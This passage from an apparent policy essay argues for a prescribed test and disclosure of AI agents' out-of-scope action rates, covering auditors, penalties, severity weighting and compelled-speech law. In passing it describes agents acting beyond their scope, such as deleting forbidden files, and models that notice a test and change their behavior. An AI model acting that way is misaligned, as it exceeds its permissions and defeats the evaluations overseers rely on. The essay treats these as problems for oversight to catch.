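They also want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's choice. A prescribed metric takes that choice away from both the company and the auditor, who may know of a better test. The rule can let auditors publish extra findings beside the prescribed figure. It should also adopt in full their recommendation that an audit finding lapse when the conditions it depends on change. If Example AI replaces its safeguards in March, the database should mark the old rate as out of date until the company files a new one.

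### Who would do the auditing

California has started to build the auditing profession this would need. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. As described, the laws cover who may audit and how auditors should behave, but not how to calculate a failure rate.

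Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on requiring evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and on setting standards for an adequate AI audit. Those standards could include a prescribed test.

The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.), published that same month, still lists a stronger evaluation ecosystem among the things California needs. Illinois has gone further by making outside evaluation compulsory, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists its law as enacted, alongside California's and New York's. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 29 commits six companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary,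 carries no penalties and sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test.

Evaluators generally sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator involved in both bills, sees as a possible conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. The draft rule could go further by charging every covered developer a levy and having the regulator assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

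### Penalties

The rule should not penalize a high rate, because its purpose is to get accurate figures. The penalty for refusing to file has to hurt a company more than publishing a bad rate would, or companies will stay silent, as some employers apparently did in New York. A developer that finds and corrects an honest mistake within 60 days should not be penalized.

The penalty for a deliberately false filing needs to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a flattering figure is worth $20 million in sales to a developer and the regulator detects one false filing in five, the fine must exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable. If log checks raise the chance of detection to 88%, a fine of about $23 million is enough. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter this developer even if the regulator caught every false filing.

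Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously. Prescribing the test reduces that risk, because developers must run it and don't have to publish the results of any extra tests. Kolt and colleagues also suggest safe harbors, which protect companies from liability arising from their reports. A narrow safe harbor would prevent a court from treating a high rate as proof of negligence by itself, but anyone the agent harmed could still sue.

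### Is the science ready?

O'Reilly's project suggests that even people who want standard disclosures can't easily agree on them. It also matters who sets the standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers often talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. Experts develop a real standard by consensus, and a recognised body typically approves it. Many AI evaluations come instead from the companies that sell the systems and use the results in their marketing. A law that prescribed one of those tests would give it the authority of a standard without the expert consensus.

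This is a good argument against prescribing an existing company test, and against O'Reilly's idea of starting with the metrics companies already use. It is weaker against the draft rule, whose test body isn't a developer. The rule's arithmetic is also old and uncontroversial, and requiring developers to count void runs doesn't depend on a mature science of AI.

The task set and the definition of scope are less secure, and a poor choice of either could misdirect developers for years. For the first two years, the figures could carry an experimental label in the database, and the test body could change the definition without new legislation. American accounting standards developed similarly. Congress required standardized financial reports in 1933 and 1934 but left the details to accountants, who refined them for decades before the present standards board took over in 1973.

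### Training to the metric

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, would object that any prescribed metric eventually stops working. Once people know how they will be judged, they aim at the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues think AI is even more prone to this problem, because a model can learn to do well on a test without anyone telling it to. They prefer rules about who reviews a system and what counts as evidence of harm to a fixed numerical target.

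A model may notice a test and change its behavior, but it normally learns from the result only if its developer trains it further, so describing models as adapting during an evaluation overstates the problem. A rule can limit this training by keeping test tasks hidden, because a developer can't easily train on tasks it has never seen. Training to the metric can also be beneficial. If a developer teaches its agent to respect scope lists in general, the agent will do better on hidden tasks and also behave better at work. Buckley and colleagues give a similar example from car safety, where manufacturers brought anti-lock brakes to the rating programs and regulators later made them compulsory.

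A prescribed rule can also include the remedies Gasser and colleagues recommend: several metrics that limit one another, independent reviews of whether each still measures what it should, and expiry dates for tests. The draft rule includes them through its companion figures, two-yearly panel and four-year limit. Their warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, a shrinking difference between the best systems, and better test results without better real-world results. If every developer's rate fell from 7% to 1% while incidents per million real tasks stayed the same, the panel should replace the test.

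### Severity

Two agents can both have a rate of 7.0% even if one only looks at forbidden files and the other deletes them. A weighted score could distinguish them, but the choice of weights would determine the ranking.

Suppose failures at the three levels of severity are worth 1, 5 and 50 points. Example AI has nine failures at the lowest level, four at the middle and one at the worst, so it gets 79 points. A rival with 14 failures, all at the middle level, gets 70 and looks safer. If the worst level is worth 10 points instead of 50, Example AI gets 39 and the rival still gets 70. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, so it is better to publish the three counts and let readers apply their own weights.

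A test of 200 tasks can't reliably detect behavior that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, so even the counts may miss the worst behavior, and incident reports have to cover it.

### Help for attackers

Attackers could learn which tricks work from a published test, or from a confidential one that leaked. The rate reveals very little, since knowing that an agent failed on 25% of blocked tasks doesn't tell a criminal how to make it fail. The tasks and logs are more sensitive, so the test body would keep them private and publish only the definition, the counts and the 20 examples. SB 53 already allows redactions to protect cybersecurity and national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Under the draft rule, a developer could redact a description of a failure but not a count.

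The test body then becomes an attractive target, so a regulator should hold the tasks only if it can protect them. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient of safety information needs strong information security, technical competence and independence, among other things.

### Smaller firms

A complete filing takes 4,000 runs, half with safeguards and half without. If each run costs $20, the total is $80,000. That is 0.016% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 4% for a start-up with $2 million in revenue. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to prepare the filing.

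The threshold exempts the start-up, but a small company can still release an agent that millions of people use. O'Reilly thinks disclosure duties should probably reach much smaller companies, while Buckley and colleagues warn that heavy regulation such as compulsory licensing would mainly hold back smaller developers. The test body could offer small firms the automated test at low cost, without requiring them to use it. Some would take the test to win customers, and the regulator could later lower the threshold if the cost per run fell.

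### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company could argue that the rule violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply that lenient test to California's requirement that clinics post a notice about state services, including abortion.

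Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California concern laws closer to AI disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about making online businesses assess and report how their services might harm children. Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects.

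A count of logged actions under a fixed definition is much closer to a plain fact. The rule is easier to defend in court if it uses the neutral term "out-of-scope" instead of "unsafe" and doesn't ask the developer to say how dangerous its agent is. Even so, the court in *X Corp.* didn't treat the required reports as commercial speech, so a judge might also apply a stricter test than *Zauderer* to a regulatory filing.

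The most robust answer is to have the test body publish the figures in its own name. The developer would have to give it access to the agent but wouldn't have to state anything publicly. The executive's signed statement would then cover only facts the test body can't observe, such as which version the developer supplied.

### If a legislature won't prescribe the formula

A legislature might instead prescribe a template without a formula. Each developer would choose its own test but fill in the same boxes for tasks, runs, failures, void runs and safeguards. Readers could then convert a rate per run into a rate per task, but they couldn't correct for one developer's tasks being easier than another's. Example AI could drop the blocked tasks and report 2.5%, but readers would at least see from the template that its test included no blocked tasks.

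A comply-or-explain rule would keep the prescribed test but let a developer decline it and give reasons. Yap and Lim use this approach for fairness reporting, with rewards for whistleblowers who expose companies that hide their real reasons. The approach suits unusual products, such as an agent that can't work in the test environment. But developers with bad results have the most reason to explain instead of comply. If six of ten developers report an average rate of 6% and the other four would have averaged 30%, the published average is 6%, while the average for all ten is 15.6%.

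With confidential filing, the regulator would see everything, while the public would see only totals or nothing at all. This protects trade secrets and may encourage candor. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing developers' names before sharing sensitive reports, but they admit that readers may guess a developer's identity from the tests it ran, which would be easy with so few frontier companies. A regulator can still use confidential figures to decide whom to investigate, but customers can't use them to choose between two agents, and the developer of the worse agent faces no public pressure from them.

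The template is the best of the three for outside readers, as long as developers must fill in the boxes for counts. It would also make it easier for the legislature to prescribe a common test later, because developers would already be keeping the records needed for the formula.
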